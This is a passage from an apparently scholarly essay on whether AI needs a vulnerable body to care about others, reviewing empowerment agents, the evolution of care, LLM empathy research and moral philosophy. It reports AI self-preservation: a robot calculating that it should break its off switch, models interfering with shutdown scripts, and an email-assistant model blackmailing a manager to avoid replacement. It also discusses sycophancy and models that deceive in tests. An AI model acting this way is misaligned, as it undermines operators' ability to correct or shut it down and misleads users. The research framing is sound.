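The cook can give the robot more options by unlocking doors. If he is likely to unlock them, the robot has a reason to keep him healthy and able to move around. Christov-Moore and colleagues similarly point out that agents can gain empowerment by pooling resources and sharing information.

But the robot could also gain by frightening the cook or locking him in the pantry so that he stops getting in its way. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent's empowerment can stay high when others are submissive. Christov-Moore and colleagues themselves say that one agent may increase its empowerment by forcing another to serve it. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, reports that when every agent selfishly seeks empowerment, all of them do well in some situations, while in others one can gain only at another's expense.

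Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, simulated two pendulums with an elastic tendon joining their tips to test what happens when one agent is stronger. Each agent could twist only its own pendulum's hinge, and tried to maximise its empowerment, meaning its influence over its own pendulum's angle. Empowerment was high when the pendulum was upright. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one down through the tendon. Agents of similar strength could get upright together, but each generally had less empowerment than a strong agent that dominated its partner.

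In another version, the researchers gave one agent the altruistic goal of maximising its partner's empowerment instead of its own. The partner then got upright in many more cases, including some in which it was too weak to do so by itself. Selfish empowerment had given the stronger agent no reason to be gentle. Two pendulums are much simpler than a society, but this is the kind of difference in power that worries people about advanced AI.

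An agent can also pay close attention to someone's options without wishing that person well. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) describes video-game characters that try to increase their own empowerment and reduce the player's. They try to stay where they can affect what the player perceives, because this gives them more chances to interfere.

### When the other stops being useful

Christov-Moore and colleagues reply, in part, that agents must plan over long periods. A cook with a burned hand is no use to the robot today, but he may unlock doors again next month. This answers the worry about temporary weakness well, but it gives the robot no reason to help a cook who will never recover, or one whom a second robot could replace.

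Planning ahead doesn't remove the danger of unequal power either. Suppose the robot and the cook repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with the same points as Albarracin and colleagues' agents (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector). Each round counts *w* times as much to the robot as the one before, and if the robot defects, the cook never cooperates again. Always cooperating is worth 3/(1 − *w*) to the robot, and always defecting is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). A robot patient enough to have a *w* above 0.5 will therefore cooperate.

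Now suppose the robot controls the food and the doors, so the cook has to keep cooperating whatever it does. Defecting then earns the robot 5/(1 − *w*), which for every *w* is more than the 3/(1 − *w*) it would get by cooperating. The robot's patience protects the cook only while he can stop cooperating. A very patient machine might even spend years removing people's ability to do so.

Solitary predators present another problem. An octopus has a soft body that tears easily, and it must keep finding food or die, yet it lives mostly alone, and some species are cannibalistic. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe solitary strategies as local optima: an octopus might do worse if it were slightly more sociable, even if a fully cooperative way of life would be better. They may be right about some animals, although hunting alone may simply be best for others. An AI that learned by small improvements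 could also get stuck in a solitary strategy.

Their most ambitious reply is that the line between self and other may blur. A robot that has learned to model its own body may use the same model to understand other bodies, and so respond to their needs as if they were its own. But if the robot used up its battery responding to other people's hunger and gained nothing from it, ordinary learning would tend to remove that response. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents could see a partner's hunger and still didn't help. The overlap between self and other would last only if something rewarded it or protected it from further learning.

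Christov-Moore and colleagues also suggest that a mortal agent can extend its striving beyond its own death by helping others who will outlive it. Many people find comfort in this. But a drive to keep one's own body working gives no reason to care what happens after that body is gone, so the agent would need a new goal. Even then, it might choose to live on through other robots rather than humans, just as people often favour those who resemble them.

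Widening the self to include some people can also harm those left out. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a grid to increase one user's empowerment while a bystander tried to reach goals on the same grid. The trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting one did in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions. This happened because the assistant's goal didn't take the bystander's options into account. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and the results depended strongly on the goal the researchers chose.

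### Care that began with offspring

A tigress drives other tigers out of her territory but feeds and defends her cubs for about two years. She is equally vulnerable in both cases. Some scientists and philosophers think concern for others began with the care of offspring.

In *Braintrust* (2011), the philosopher Patricia Churchland argues that evolution adapted the brain systems animals use to look after themselves, so that mammals also became distressed when their young were in danger. In some species this concern later spread to mates, relatives and friends. One of her main examples compares prairie voles, which form lasting pairs and whose fathers help raise the young, with montane voles, which generally do neither. Churchland connects the difference to the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin and to where the brain responds to them. The chemistry is probably more complicated, since in 2023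 researchers found that prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors still formed pairs. Both kinds of vole are small prey animals that are easily hurt, so vulnerability can't explain why only one of them forms such bonds.

The psychologist Stephanie Preston traces human altruism to the way rats retrieve their pups. *The Altruistic Urge* (2022) discusses a 1969 experiment in which mother rats pressed a bar to make a pup slide down a chute, then carried it to their nest. Some did this hundreds of times. Female rats that have never given birth usually avoid pups at first. In 1972 Joseph Terkel and Jay Rosenblatt gave such rats blood from new mothers, and most began to care for pups within about a day, although the blood had not made their own bodies any easier to harm.

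Preston thinks people feel the strongest urge to help when they know how to and when the other person is helpless, distressed and in immediate need, as babies often are. This urge is almost the opposite of valuing reliable partners. Frans de Waal likewise thinks empathy began with maternal care, because mothers who responded to their young left more surviving offspring. Evolution could therefore favour a mother's concern even if her newborn never repaid her.

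This account partly supports the bodily view. If Churchland is right, care for others in mammals reuses systems that first protected the animal itself, so vulnerability contributed to its origin. However, those systems also had to be extended to others, which was worthwhile because the young were helpless. Giving a robot a battery and a fragile shell would at most lead it to protect itself, without extending that protection to others.

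Cruz discusses moral foundations theory, which traces compassion for suffering to parental care, and acknowledges that AI need not start out helpless or have parents. He thinks his own three foundations are more basic and would still apply. But if compassion does come from parental care, an AI with only those three could bargain fairly with people who have something to offer and ignore everyone else.

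Parental care is also a narrow model for morality. A male lion may kill another male's cubs and then protect his own. A designer who wanted a machine to treat people as a mother treats her young would have to make sure that it counted everyone as its young.

### Would it let anyone switch it off?

Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that a mortal agent may resist shutdown, and this risk follows closely from their definitions. If nobody will restart the agent, being switched off is a terminal state, which it has a basic drive to avoid. It might find a temporary shutdown more acceptable. They compare different time horizons using the example of sleep, which makes an animal more vulnerable for a few hours but helps it survive in the long run. An agent might treat maintenance the same way if it trusted its operators to wake it unchanged, but operators may need to switch a machine off to change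 it or get rid of it.

A designer could also give weight to the operator's control. Suppose a running robot can bring about eight different results, which gives it 3 bits of empowerment, and the operator's choice between on and off is worth 1 bit. If the operator is about to switch the robot off and the robot weights these bits equally, it should break the switch, because it would keep 3 bits and the operator would lose only 1. It should leave the switch alone only if the operator's bit counts more than three times as much as one of its own. For a robot that could bring about 1,024 results, or 10 bits, the weight would have to be more than ten. With a fixed weight, a robot that kept growing more capable would eventually resist.

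*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) treats a robot's self-preservation, its protection of people and its responsiveness to them as separate matters. It regards robots as tools and explicitly excludes machines built as self-preserving life forms. It adds that stopping at once isn't always safe. For example, a robot lowering a patient into a bath should finish before it switches off.

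An AI without a fragile body could also resist being shut down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so almost any goal gives a machine some reason to stay on. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some of OpenAI's language models, which have no bodies to protect, had interfered with a script meant to shut them down. But a machine that has survival as a goal in itself would have a reason to resist shutdown even after it had delivered the coffee.

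Christov-Moore and colleagues worry about a powerful agent with no stake in the world, and they may be right to if the agent cares only about counting sand. But a machine could have a stake in how people's lives go without having one in its own survival. Evolution produced parents who will die for their young even though it started with animals that protected themselves, and an engineer doesn't have to start with self-protection.

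## Can AI without a body learn to share human values?

A language model has no body to maintain, and it has learned most of what it knows about people from their writing. It might still judge as people do or act as people would want. Testing whether it could also care about anyone for their own sake is harder.

### What people born blind know about colour

People blind from birth have never seen a colour but hear colour words all the time, so they offer a test of how much someone can learn about an experience without having it.

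In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and their colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. But the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both expected two bananas or two stop signs to match in colour more often than two cars, and gave similar reasons. In an earlier study, blind and sighted people agreed fairly well about the shape, size and texture of animals. They disagreed most about colour, although sighted people find it the easiest of these features to put into words. Blind people seem to work out a good deal from other things they know, rather than just memorising descriptions.

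They also have other senses, so these studies can't show what a system with no senses at all could learn. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this more directly. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,400 words, using the same instructions people had followed. Some questions were general, such as how good or exciting a thing is. Others asked how much people experience it through a particular sense or by moving a particular part of the body. The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another.

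| Kind of question | Tests with no clear shortfall, all four models | The same, GPT-4 only |
|---|---|---|
| General | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The models did best on the features that matter most for judging harm. Even GPT-3.5's ratings of how good or bad things are correlated at 0.90 with people's average ratings. A model like this may correctly rate a burn as bad while capturing little about how a burned hand moves.

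On interoception, the sense of the body's interior, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another, with a gap of 0.11 standard deviations. The gap was 1.84 for GPT-3.5 and 4.06 for Gemini. GPT-4 and Gemini had both learned from pictures as well as text, so pictures alone can't explain GPT-4's success. Pictures do seem to have helped with visual features, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways.

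Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including much newer ones. They asked each model for four things that came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". Compared with people, the models listed more word associations and fewer emotions and internal states. The best model's pattern of answers correlated at only 0.37 with people's, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. But when the researchers asked for ratings of features such as emotion, the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people.

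A model may have learned a fair amount about feelings but not mention them unless asked. If a restaurant owner asked it how to speed up the kitchen, it might propose a layout in which cooks carry hot pans past each other, even though it would identify the danger if he asked about burns. This is only a guess, because listing associations is a different task from giving advice. More training might help. *Large Language Models Without Grounding* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on 2,000 human ratings made a model much better at estimating when people learn words, and suggests a similar approach to bodily experience.

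### Judging and helping

Danica Dillion and her colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5's moral judgements with people's in 464 short scenarios and found a correlation of 0.95. The scenarios came from earlier research, so some may have been in the model's training data. Vanessa Cheung and her colleagues (2025) found larger differences. In moral dilemmas, language models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and most also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. A model with this bias might answer "no" to both "Should I treat the cook now?" and "Should I let him wait?"

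In the same study, the models were more willing than people to give up something for the good of a group. Qiaozhu Mei and his colleagues (2024) likewise found that ChatGPT was unusually generous in games about sharing money, playing as if its partner's winnings mattered as much as its own. But a chatbot can't spend its winnings, so it loses nothing by giving them away. If it needed the money to survive, its generosity would be more impressive but probably less common.

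### Replies that sound kind

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 556 people. Participants read about someone's good or bad experience and compared replies from AI and from people. They preferred the AI's replies and rated them as more compassionate, even when the human replies came from expert crisis responders. This was still true when participants knew which replies were the AI's. However, they were judging replies to somebody else, and might have felt differently if the experience had been their own.

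People's feelings about a reply depend partly on who they think wrote it. In 2025 Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and their colleagues showed people replies that AI had written. Those who were told that a person had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review, finds that across the research, AI's wording gets higher ratings than people's, but believing that AI wrote something lowers its rating. In Ovsyannikova's experiments, the better wording evidently outweighed the effect of the AI label.

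People may still want a human reply. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports research in which participants chose whether a human or an AI would respond to them. According to *The AI empathy paradox*, they picked a human 57% to 62% of the time across four studies, yet rated ChatGPT's replies as better at making them feel heard.

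How empathetic people consider AI also depends on the kind of trouble. Carrilho et al. found that people consider human carers more empathetic than AI about physical pain, but roughly as empathetic as AI about mental distress. The cook might want a person to look at his hand but be content to tell a chatbot that he is worried about his job. These are beliefs about AI, and people could be wrong about what a carer needs to understand pain.

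Some of AI's lead in studies of compassion might also come from telling people what they want to hear. Myra Cheng and her colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. After talking to a flattering model about a quarrel, participants were less willing to make peace, but they rated its answers more highly.

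### Do emotion representations change what a model does?

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They then calculated a pattern of internal activity for each one. For fear, in outline, this was

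fear pattern = average activity in the fear stories − average activity across all the emotions.

The researchers could then measure how strongly the pattern appeared while the model read or wrote other text. They could also add some of the pattern to the model's activity or subtract some, which is called steering, and see what the model did.

In one test, a user wrote that he felt great after taking Tylenol (paracetamol) for pain and asked for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which can be fatal, the model's pattern for "terrified" became stronger, although the user still expressed only relief. The model has never been ill, but it detected a danger that the user had missed. This is a small piece of evidence against the epistemic reading, the view that only a being that can be hurt knows what harm is.

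The patterns also affected the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between two activities at a time and gave each activity an Elo score, like a chess player's rating. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average. Under the usual Elo formula, that increase would raise an activity's win rate against an equally rated rival from 50% to about 77%.

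In a test published in April 2026, an early version of the model played a company's email assistant that was about to be replaced, and it blackmailed the manager responsible over an affair in 22% of runs. Adding a little of the "desperate" pattern raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" reduced it to zero. As with the models that turned toxic after a few wrong trivia answers, the missing body can't explain the difference, because the model lacked one in every run. People with bodies blackmail each other too. (The researchers used an early version because the final one was too good at recognising the test.)

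The "loving" pattern had a less obvious effect. One user believed that his paintings predicted the future and had become afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely disagreed and suggested that he talk to someone about his anxiety. With more of the pattern, it told him he had a gift, and with less, it disagreed more bluntly. The pattern seems to represent affection better than concern for what happens to him, since a friend who loved him would be worried. Flattery also causes trouble outside the laboratory. Sofroniew and colleagues mention that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after many users complained about it.

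These experiments show that emotion concepts help control the model's behaviour, but they don't show that it feels anything. The model also uses the same patterns for its own replies, the user's messages and characters in stories. A novelist can likewise represent a murderer's rage to decide what he will do next without being angry herself.

The patterns also mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, while a person who has had bad news stays sad for hours. This difference may matter less than it seems, because the model can look back at the earlier conversation when needed. Sofroniew and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) agrees that the best current evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

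Emotional behaviour is weaker evidence of feelings in a language model than in a person, because the model could have picked it up from human writing. We have no direct evidence of other people's feelings either, and rely on what they say and do, but their brains and bodies are much like our own.

A model can recognise kindness without being committed to it, as some people with psychopathy do. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports that simple detectors reading the internal activity of three small models could separate empathic from unempathic text almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.996 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the three models had had its safety training deliberately removed.

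### Training a model to treat self and other alike

Someone with affective empathy feels something similar to what the other person feels. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to build a version of this that doesn't require a body. They call it self-other overlap, which means that a model's internal activity is similar when it processes information about itself and about another.

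They gave a model pairs of prompts. In one, the model itself planned to steal something and had to suggest a room to itself. In the other, "Bob" planned the theft and the model had to suggest a room to Bob. For each pair, they calculated

loss = average of (*a*ₛₑₗf − *a*ₒₜₕₑᵣ)²,

where *a* is the activity of one unit in a chosen layer of the model and the average is over all the units in that layer. They then adjusted the model to make this number smaller. If two units had activities of 3 and 1 for the first prompt and 1 and 1 for the second, the loss would be (4 + 0)/2 = 2. It would be 0 if the activities matched.

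In the test, the model played someone who wanted to steal a valuable object. A burglar called Bob asked which room it was in, and pointing him to the wrong room counted as deception.

| Model | Deceived Bob before training | When told to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

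The training did little harm to the models' general abilities, and they could still nearly always tell when Bob's beliefs differed from their own. Its effects also carried over to some new situations. In a treasure hunt story, the two larger models completely stopped deceiving Bob, but Mistral still did so 99.7% of the time.

These effects are large, but the training prompts closely resembled the main test. A model that handles Bob's case like its own will tend to send him to the right room, whether or not it cares about him, because it has no reason to send itself to the wrong one. It is also not obviously kind to tell a burglar where the valuables are. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were simple and that they had not yet tested models that hide their intentions over a long period.

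*Artificial Empathy* (2026) objects that the method rests mainly on intuition and works only if researchers can correctly locate a model's representations of self and other. That looks difficult given the results of Sofroniew and colleagues, who found one set of emotion patterns for whoever is speaking and another for the other person in the conversation. Neither set belonged specifically to the AI, so the "self" that researchers find might be whichever character is talking.

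Even perfect self-other overlap would lead a model to help others only if the model looked after itself. A nurse who treats a cook's burn as she would her own will cool it, because she would want her own burn cooled. A language model has no body to burn, so even if it responded to "the cook is burned" exactly as it responds to "I am burned", it would still need a reason to do something about burns. Homeostatic coupling supplies one by making the other's need count in the agent's own drive. A defender of self-other overlap might answer that a language model has already learned from human writing that burns are bad for anyone. But then the help would come mostly from that knowledge and whatever makes the model act on it, not from the overlap.

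### Should people want empathy from AI?

In "In Principle Obstacles for Empathic AI" (2022), Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argue that AI can't replace human empathy in health care. Halpern, a psychiatrist, thinks a good doctor's feelings guide her attention to what matters to a particular patient. For example, if a cook with a burned hand sounds oddly flat, a doctor who is moved by this may ask a question that reveals the cook's fear of losing his job. Montemayor and his co-authors think AI can have the cognitive part of empathy but not this emotional part, so patients who get AI instead of a person lose something they need.

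Their account of how good doctors work is convincing, but it doesn't show that only feelings can guide attention in this way. A system without feelings might learn from thousands of consultations that a flat voice often hides a worry, and ask the same question that the doctor's feeling led her to ask. The studies of written replies can't show whether current AI does this well, since answering one message is much easier than looking after a patient for months.

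The psychologist Anat Perry argues in "AI Will Never Convey the Essence of Human Empathy" (2023) that human empathy matters because people have limited time and energy to give. When a nurse stays after her shift to sit with the cook, he learns that he matters to her. Perry accepts that AI may find comforting words, but a chatbot will talk to anyone for as long as they like, so he can't learn this from its attention. This may explain why Wenger's participants often chose a human reply even though they rated the AI's wording more highly. Like Levinas's giver of bread, Perry's carer has to give something up. A robot with limited charge could do that too, although people's time is limited partly because they get tired and die.

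Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron, Jason D'Cruz and Paul Bloom defend AI's expressions of empathy in "In Praise of Empathic AI" (2024). People find empathy tiring, often avoid it, and give more of it to their own group. AI can respond patiently to everybody, and its words may comfort someone even if it feels nothing. Ovsyannikova says in the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders* that AI offers this "without the emotional strain that humans experience". In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Desmond Ong notes that he can text an AI at two in the morning. Inzlicht and his co-authors also see risks, such as people coming to prefer an endlessly patient machine to their friends.

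The two sides disagree more about what empathy is for than about AI. If the cook can't sleep because his hand hurts, a chatbot may calm him down, which is what Inzlicht and his co-authors care about. He may also want to matter to somebody, as Perry says, and the chatbot can't give him that unless it cares about him. He could reasonably want both, using the chatbot at night and calling his sister in the morning.

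The case for empathic AI therefore depends on whether it does people good. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) warn that their own studies of emotional support covered only minor troubles, recruited employed Americans online, and measured the effects immediately afterwards. Cathy Fang and her colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier at the end and to socialise less with other people, although lonely people may have used it more. Tronto's last phase of care is finding out how the person has responded, which a chatbot would fail to do if it never asked whether the cook had spoken to anyone else.

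## Can reason ground moral concern without shared suffering?

A chatbot that feels nothing for the cook might still have a reason to help him. Many philosophers have thought that anyone who reasons well can see that other people's needs count, even without feeling anything about their suffering. If so, an AI might become moral by thinking clearly. But knowing what we owe other people is different from being moved by it.

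### Kant's cold man

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), imagines a man who usually enjoys helping people but is now so full of grief that their troubles no longer touch him. He helps anyway, because it is his duty. Kant thinks this is the first time his help has real moral worth. Kant then imagines an honest man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's suffering, perhaps because he bears his own patiently and expects everyone else to do the same. This man can also help from duty.

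Aristotle would have expected a man this tough to lack pity. Kant agrees that such a man might lack it, but thinks he can still be good. Kant invented the cold man, so the example only illustrates what Kant believed was possible.

Kant contrasts such people with a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but only while it pays. A chatbot might behave well in tests for a similar reason, and we couldn't tell from its behaviour alone. Kant thinks we can't be certain about people either, since even strict self-examination may miss a hidden selfish motive.

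Kant also insists that the moral law applies to every rational being. The rule against lying would bind a rational Martian, so it can't rest on anything peculiar to human nature. The cold man does need one feeling, respect for the law, but Kant says that reason produces it. *Kant and Respect* explains that in his later work he held that humans can't recognise any duty without moral feeling.

A machine without feelings would therefore lack something that people need to be moral. But in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant says that a being without sensibility could not feel respect because it would have no contrary desires for the moral law to hold in check. Such a being might do right without a struggle. AI agents are not obviously like this. An agent whose goal is to win at chess may come into conflict with people's interests, and something has to hold that goal in check.

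### Would a being without needs have to help anyone?

Kant tests a policy by asking whether someone could will that everybody follow it, as if it were a law of nature. One of his examples is a prosperous man who harms nobody but sees no reason to help people in trouble. The argument against this man's policy has five steps.

1. His policy is never to help anyone.
2. If this policy were a law of nature, nobody would help anybody.
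3. The human race could survive in such a world, so he can imagine it without contradiction.
4. But he may need help one day, and he would then want it.
5. So he can't consistently will that nobody ever helps.

The argument doesn't require him to feel for other people. But step 4 assumes that he might need help, so the argument fails for a being that could never need it. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that it may fail for some human beings too. A strong man might weigh the odds and decide that he would gain more if everyone looked after himself. Kant makes a very similar complaint about the Golden Rule in a footnote, where he says that many people would gladly do without others' help if this excused them from giving any.

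The philosopher Barbara Herman defends Kant's argument in "Mutual Aid and Respect for Persons" (1984). She thinks Sidgwick's reading makes it a question about insurance, whose answer depends on how much risk a person will accept. According to *Herman on Mutual Aid (II)* (2012), a commentary on her essay, she starts instead from what agents need in order to act. They can use their own powers, things, and other people's help, but nobody can be sure that the first two will always be enough.

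An extreme Stoic might answer by promising to give up any aim that turned out to require help. But he doesn't control his circumstances, and he might need help just to keep his promise, for instance when strongly tempted. Herman also thinks a rational being cannot give up some ends. She connects these with Kant's idea of "true needs", which include whatever people need to go on acting as rational agents. A human being therefore can't rationally reject all help in advance, however unlikely he seems to need it.

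In this theory, vulnerability is a fact about agents, not a feeling, and it determines what the moral law requires of them. Herman accepts that rational beings who did not depend on one another would still be subject to the moral law but would have no duty of mutual aid. The commentary calls this surprising, since Kant's law is meant for all rational beings, and expresses doubt that she has fully avoided appealing to self-interest. Kant's later work gives her some support, though. In a passage quoted on the course page *Kant's ethics*, he calls people "needy rational beings" whom nature has united in one dwelling place.

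Roberts would probably call this a weak claim about embodiment, one that many ethical theories can accept. A strong claim would require philosophers to give up some usual assumptions, such as the use of universal principles. Herman keeps the universal principle and uses facts about human beings to work out what it requires.

Her argument depends on needing help, which is different from being able to suffer. An AI agent with ends of its own would need people to run power stations and replace broken servers, so it might owe them help even if nothing could hurt it. An AI that could do all this for itself would not have this duty, which is awkward because people would have the most reason to fear that AI.

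Kant has another argument that avoids the problem. He says that rational beings are ends in themselves, and that anyone who takes this fully seriously must adopt their ends as her own, as far as she can. So the nurse should help the cook because he is a rational being, whether or not she will ever need him. Sidgwick objected that Kant values people for their reason, while most of what they want comes from desires that have little to do with reason. If so, it is unclear why respect for the cook's reason should oblige anyone to relieve his pain.

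A Kantian can reply that the cook sets himself goals and can't pursue them with a useless hand. This answer works well for the cook but less well for a newborn or a mouse, which can suffer without using reason to set goals. A machine that helped people only because they set themselves goals might overlook both.

### The patient in the next bed

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel starts from pain. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagines lying in a hospital burns ward and wanting morphine. The patient in the next bed says he hopes they will both get some. Nagel can see why the man wants morphine for himself, but pretends not to understand why he would want it for Nagel too, and asks whether the groaning bothers him.

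Nagel thinks this bafflement is absurd. He argues that the pain is bad because of how it feels, not because of whose it is, so it gives anybody a reason to want it to stop. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he had compared concern for others with prudence. A woman who has just eaten may still buy food for tomorrow because she knows that her hunger tomorrow will be as real as her hunger today. Concern for others similarly depends on recognizing that their hunger is equally real.

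Someone can agree that everyone has a reason to relieve their own pain but deny that anyone has a reason to relieve other people's. Each runner in a race has a reason to win but no reason to want the others to win. Nagel came to accept that many reasons are like the runners', but he still thought pain was different. His case relies heavily on what pain is like for the person who has it.

A machine that had never felt pain couldn't start from its own experience of pain, as Nagel does. It could still learn from many reports that people in severe pain want it to end and can hardly think about anything else. It would then believe that pain is bad because others say so, much as someone born unable to feel physical pain does. In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), Nagel argued that we can't learn what a bat's experience is like from facts about its body and behaviour. By the same reasoning,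 the machine would be missing something about the cook's pain, though it might not need that to decide to call a doctor.

Christine Korsgaard, another American philosopher, argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that reasons are never private. When a student and her busy teacher look for a time to meet that suits them both, each treats the other's reasons as bearing on what they should do together. Korsgaard draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there cannot be a private language. If the cook shouts that someone is hurting him, and that person speaks his language, she can't hear the shout as mere noise, and he has given her a reason to stop.

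If reasons are public in this way, language models seem well placed to understand them, since they learned from what people wrote for each other. But understanding a reason doesn't commit anyone to acting on it. A chess player understands why her opponent wants to trap her king, and she still tries to prevent it. Korsgaard could reply that the players have agreed to compete, but a torturer may also understand every word of his victim's plea and ignore it.

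### The point of view of the universe

Sidgwick looked for self-evident moral principles. He thought it was self-evident that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's, and that a rational being should aim at the good in general. But it seemed just as evident to him that a person should look after her own good. He never found an argument that settled conflicts between the two, and he called this problem the dualism of practical reason.

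De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, use evolution to decide between self-interest and impartial concern. Animals that favoured themselves and their relatives left more descendants, so we would probably find selfishness and partiality reasonable whether or not they were. Natural selection doesn't so easily explain the principle that we should care equally about all strangers. They conclude that this principle is more likely to come from reason, and that we should favour impartiality over self-interest.

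Guy Kahane replies in *Evolution and impartiality* that the argument defeats itself. Evolution also explains why we think suffering is bad, since animals that minded being injured were more likely to survive. If the explanation discredits partiality, it discredits this belief too, and without it an impartial person has much less reason to relieve anybody's suffering. If we can defend the belief, the argument against partiality no longer works.

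A utilitarian could answer that we know suffering is bad from experiencing it, not from an inherited intuition. A being that had never suffered would still have to take other people's word that suffering is bad.

Impartiality might be easier for an AI than for people in one respect. Crisp (2025) examines how the case for egoism depends on assumptions about personal identity. Those assumptions would be even shakier for a program running in a thousand copies, since it might be unclear whose good counted as its own. A language model could still learn partiality from human writing.

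If impartial reasons apply to machines, machines have extensive duties to help others. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), Peter Singer argued that we ought to prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* likewise treats rescuing someone as a strong obligation when the danger to the rescuer is not severe. A machine that nothing could harm would therefore rarely be excused from a rescue because of danger to itself.

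### Can reasoning move anyone?

The Scottish philosopher David Hume would have doubted that any of these arguments could move someone who didn't already care. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he says that we use reason to learn facts and how ideas are related, and that this knowledge affects what we do only if we already want something. A nurse may work out that cool water will ease a burn, but she turns on the tap only if she wants to ease it. Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

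If he is right, an AI could understand Nagel's argument perfectly and still not be moved to act on it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis has a similar implication, although Bostrom says it doesn't depend on Hume's theory.

In *Morality* (1972), the English philosopher Bernard Williams discusses the amoralist, a person who sees no reason to do what morality requires. One of his examples is a gangster who cares about his mother. Williams thinks this man already understands what it is to do something because another person needs it. To become moral, he would have to extend his sympathy to more people, which doesn't require a wholly new way of thinking. Someone who cares about nobody has no sympathy to extend. Williams thinks it would be silly to try to argue such a person into morality, but he doesn't think this makes morality irrational for everyone else.

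In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), Williams argues that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from motives he already has. Deliberation can include imagination, so a man who vividly pictures his wife's life may come to want to treat her better. If no such deliberation could move him, we can call him cruel or selfish, but Williams thinks we can't truly say that he has a reason to change. On this view, the sand-counting machine would have no reason to help the cook, and failing to help would not be a mistake.

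Nagel answers that a desire can result from seeing a reason. The woman who buys tomorrow's food wants to buy it because she has realised that she will be hungry. Everyone who acts has a desire, but that doesn't show that the desire came first.

Korsgaard replies to Williams in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986). She agrees that reasons must be able to move us, but only insofar as we are rational. A man with toothache may keep putting off the dentist even though he badly wants the pain to stop. We call him irrational, but we still think he has a reason to go. A person unmoved by the cook's pain might be failing in a similar way, so indifference alone doesn't settle whether that person has a reason to care. But Korsgaard still needs a separate argument that reason requires concern for others, and the arguments of Kant and Nagel are both open to dispute.

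Hume's argument doesn't support the bodily view much either. He says reason needs a desire to work with, but his argument doesn't show that the desire must come from a body that can suffer. Evolution gave people some of their desires, and a designer might train a machine to have a lasting aim of helping people. One could object that an aim without feeling isn't really a desire, but the machine might still help the cook.

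The gap between knowing what is right and being moved to do it matters for testing AI. GPT-3.5's moral judgements agreed closely with people's, which suggests that it could identify what most people think we owe each other, but not that this knowledge governed its behaviour. Likewise, the email assistant that blackmailed a manager could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong.

### Conscience without empathy

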